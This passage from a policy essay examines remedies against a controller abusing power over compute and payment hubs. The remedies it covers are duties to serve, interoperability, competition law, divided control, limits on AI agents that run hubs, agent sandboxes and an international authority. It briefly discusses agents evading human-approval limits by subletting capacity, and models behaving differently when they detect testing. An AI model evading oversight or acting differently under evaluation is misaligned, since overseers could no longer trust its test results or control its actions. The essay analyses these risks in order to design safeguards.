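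When whoever controls a hub overuses that power, the hub's users have a motive to build another, but they may fail. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, many of them aimed at foreign firms with no American presence. Farrell and Newman report that France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet." France, Germany and Britain then created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, in part because firms still feared losing their American business. Russia had more success with a narrower aim. Its central bank began building its own messaging system in 2014, after politicians abroad proposed cutting Russia off from SWIFT. When several Russian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2022, Russian banks could still message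 each other, though few foreign banks have joined the Russian system.

### Duties to serve

Private protection is expensive partly because each user has to buy its own. A rule that limits the hub can protect every user, if someone enforces it and the hub's controller can't evade it by changing its commercial terms.

Railways and telephone companies have long had a duty to serve all comers on reasonable terms, usually under a regulator's supervision. A similar duty would forbid Hub to drop User for keeping its customer list, but Hub could still punish User in other ways. If Hub raised its list price to 60 and gave "preferred" customers a discount of 30, it would refuse nobody, yet User would still lose 30 a month by refusing a demand, as before. Hub could also put User at the back of every queue, or deny it service and call that a security measure. Some security exception is necessary, because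 a payment network has to be able to exclude fraudsters. To prevent abuse of the exception, the regulator would need to see the evidence and be able to restore service within hours.

Requiring equal prices would close the discount loophole, but it would also ban discounts that reflect real differences in the supplier's costs. In the deposit example, the supplier broke even by charging 50 to a buyer who left a deposit and 80 to one who didn't. Williamson criticises the application of the Robinson-Patman Act, an American law against certain kinds of price discrimination, for ignoring such differences. A better rule might let Hub give discounts for published reasons that affect its own costs, such as a deposit, and ban discounts for favours. Hub would then have an incentive to invent cost savings, and the regulator would need to understand Hub's business well enough to detect this.

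### Interoperability

Interoperability rules make it easier for users to leave. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching. As adopted, it bans switching charges from January 2027. National authorities enforce it. If a similar rule made Hub's free tools work on other suppliers' machines, User could take the tools and keep its outside option of 40, and its exposure would be 40 instead of 70.

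A controller can comply with interoperability rules and still keep its customers dependent. It could let them export their data but reserve its best features for those who stay, or offer a large discount for a five-year contract. Customers would be free to leave, but they would lose a lot by doing so. Interoperability also does little where nobody has spare capacity, because a customer with the right to move its model to another data centre would have nowhere to move it.

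### Competition law

Competition authorities can act against a dominant company that abuses its position, and in many countries its rivals and customers can sue. In one early American case, a group of railways controlled a physical hub, the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railways on reasonable terms. American courts have since become much more reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals.

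Hub could avoid trouble with competition authorities for a long time by charging low prices. Authorities look for high prices, or for prices below cost that drive out rivals, and a price of 30 for compute that is worth 100 looks like healthy competition. To see a problem, they would have to notice that Hub collects favours instead of money. They also work slowly. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and won the final appeal in 2024. Competition law might make Hub's owner more careful, but User would need other protection until the case was over.

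### Divided control

Users can own a hub jointly, as banks own SWIFT, or require several operators to approve each refusal of service. Suppose three independent operators vote, and each would wrongly agree to a refusal 20 percent of the time. If two votes are enough, a wrongful refusal passes about 10 percent of the time. If all three must agree, the figure falls to 0.8 percent, but a single careless or bribed operator can also keep a fraudster connected. Three copies of the same AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they might provide little more protection than one.

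The members would enforce this arrangement through the hub's charter, and could go to court if an operator ignored it. A large member could still gain control of the hub without breaking a rule by selling smaller members something they needed on generous terms, which would give them a reason to vote with it. The arrangement would also be vulnerable to outside pressure, since joint ownership didn't protect SWIFT from American threats.

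### Limits on agents that run hubs

Lawmakers could also restrict what AI agents may do at a hub. The case for this is strongest for cloud accounts and payment systems, where being refused service does harm almost at once. An agent might be allowed to control cooling and assign jobs to machines, while a person would have to approve dropping a customer or changing one customer's terms. Financial supervisors could enforce this for payments through the licences they already issue. Cloud companies generally don't need a licence, so governments would have to create one or put the duty into contracts with large customers.

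The obvious evasion is to employ someone who approves everything without reading it. The supervisor could test for this by submitting a few unreasonable refusals and seeing whether the person stops them. It is harder to prevent an agent from renting half of a data centre and subletting it to others. Legally the agent would be a customer rather than the operator, but the agents that rented from it would depend on it just as User depends on Hub. The limit would therefore have to cover anyone who controls a large share of the capacity, whatever their role in the contract.

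*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomasev and colleagues, considers separating agents' trade from the human economy. It classifies agent economies by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily transactions cross their boundaries. A designed "sandbox" with a closed boundary could keep a crisis among agents from spreading to people. According to the paper, decisions about openness will probably differ by sector, and agents in riskier fields may have to pass tests in a closed sandbox first. Such a requirement would suit agents that run hubs, though the results would be less reliable if models could tell they were being tested.

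A sandbox's organiser would enforce its boundary, but traders would have a strong incentive to breach it. If agents earned credits that had no value outside the sandbox, somebody would soon offer to buy the credits for real money. A useful agent economy also needs some openings, because the agents' compute and electricity come from outside. If all trade has to pass through one gate, whoever operates the gate can monitor trade and cut agents off, so the sandbox would need the same protections as any other hub.

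### Hirschman's international authority

In 1945, Hirschman proposed the most radical remedy, which was to transfer the power to interrupt trade from governments to an international authority. In a 1978 self-criticism, he called the idea naive. The governments with the most leverage would have had to give it up voluntarily, since nobody could have forced them.

The proposal is more practical for companies than it was for countries. A legislature can take away a data-centre company's right to choose its customers, whether or not the company agrees. But it can't stop a foreign government from ordering the company to cut somebody off, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. Protection against such orders would need a treaty among the few countries that host the main hubs, and the members would have to enforce it against each other.

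An international authority would also need compute and technical advice. If it relied on one company for both, that company could offer excellent service at a low price for years, until the authority could hardly do without it.
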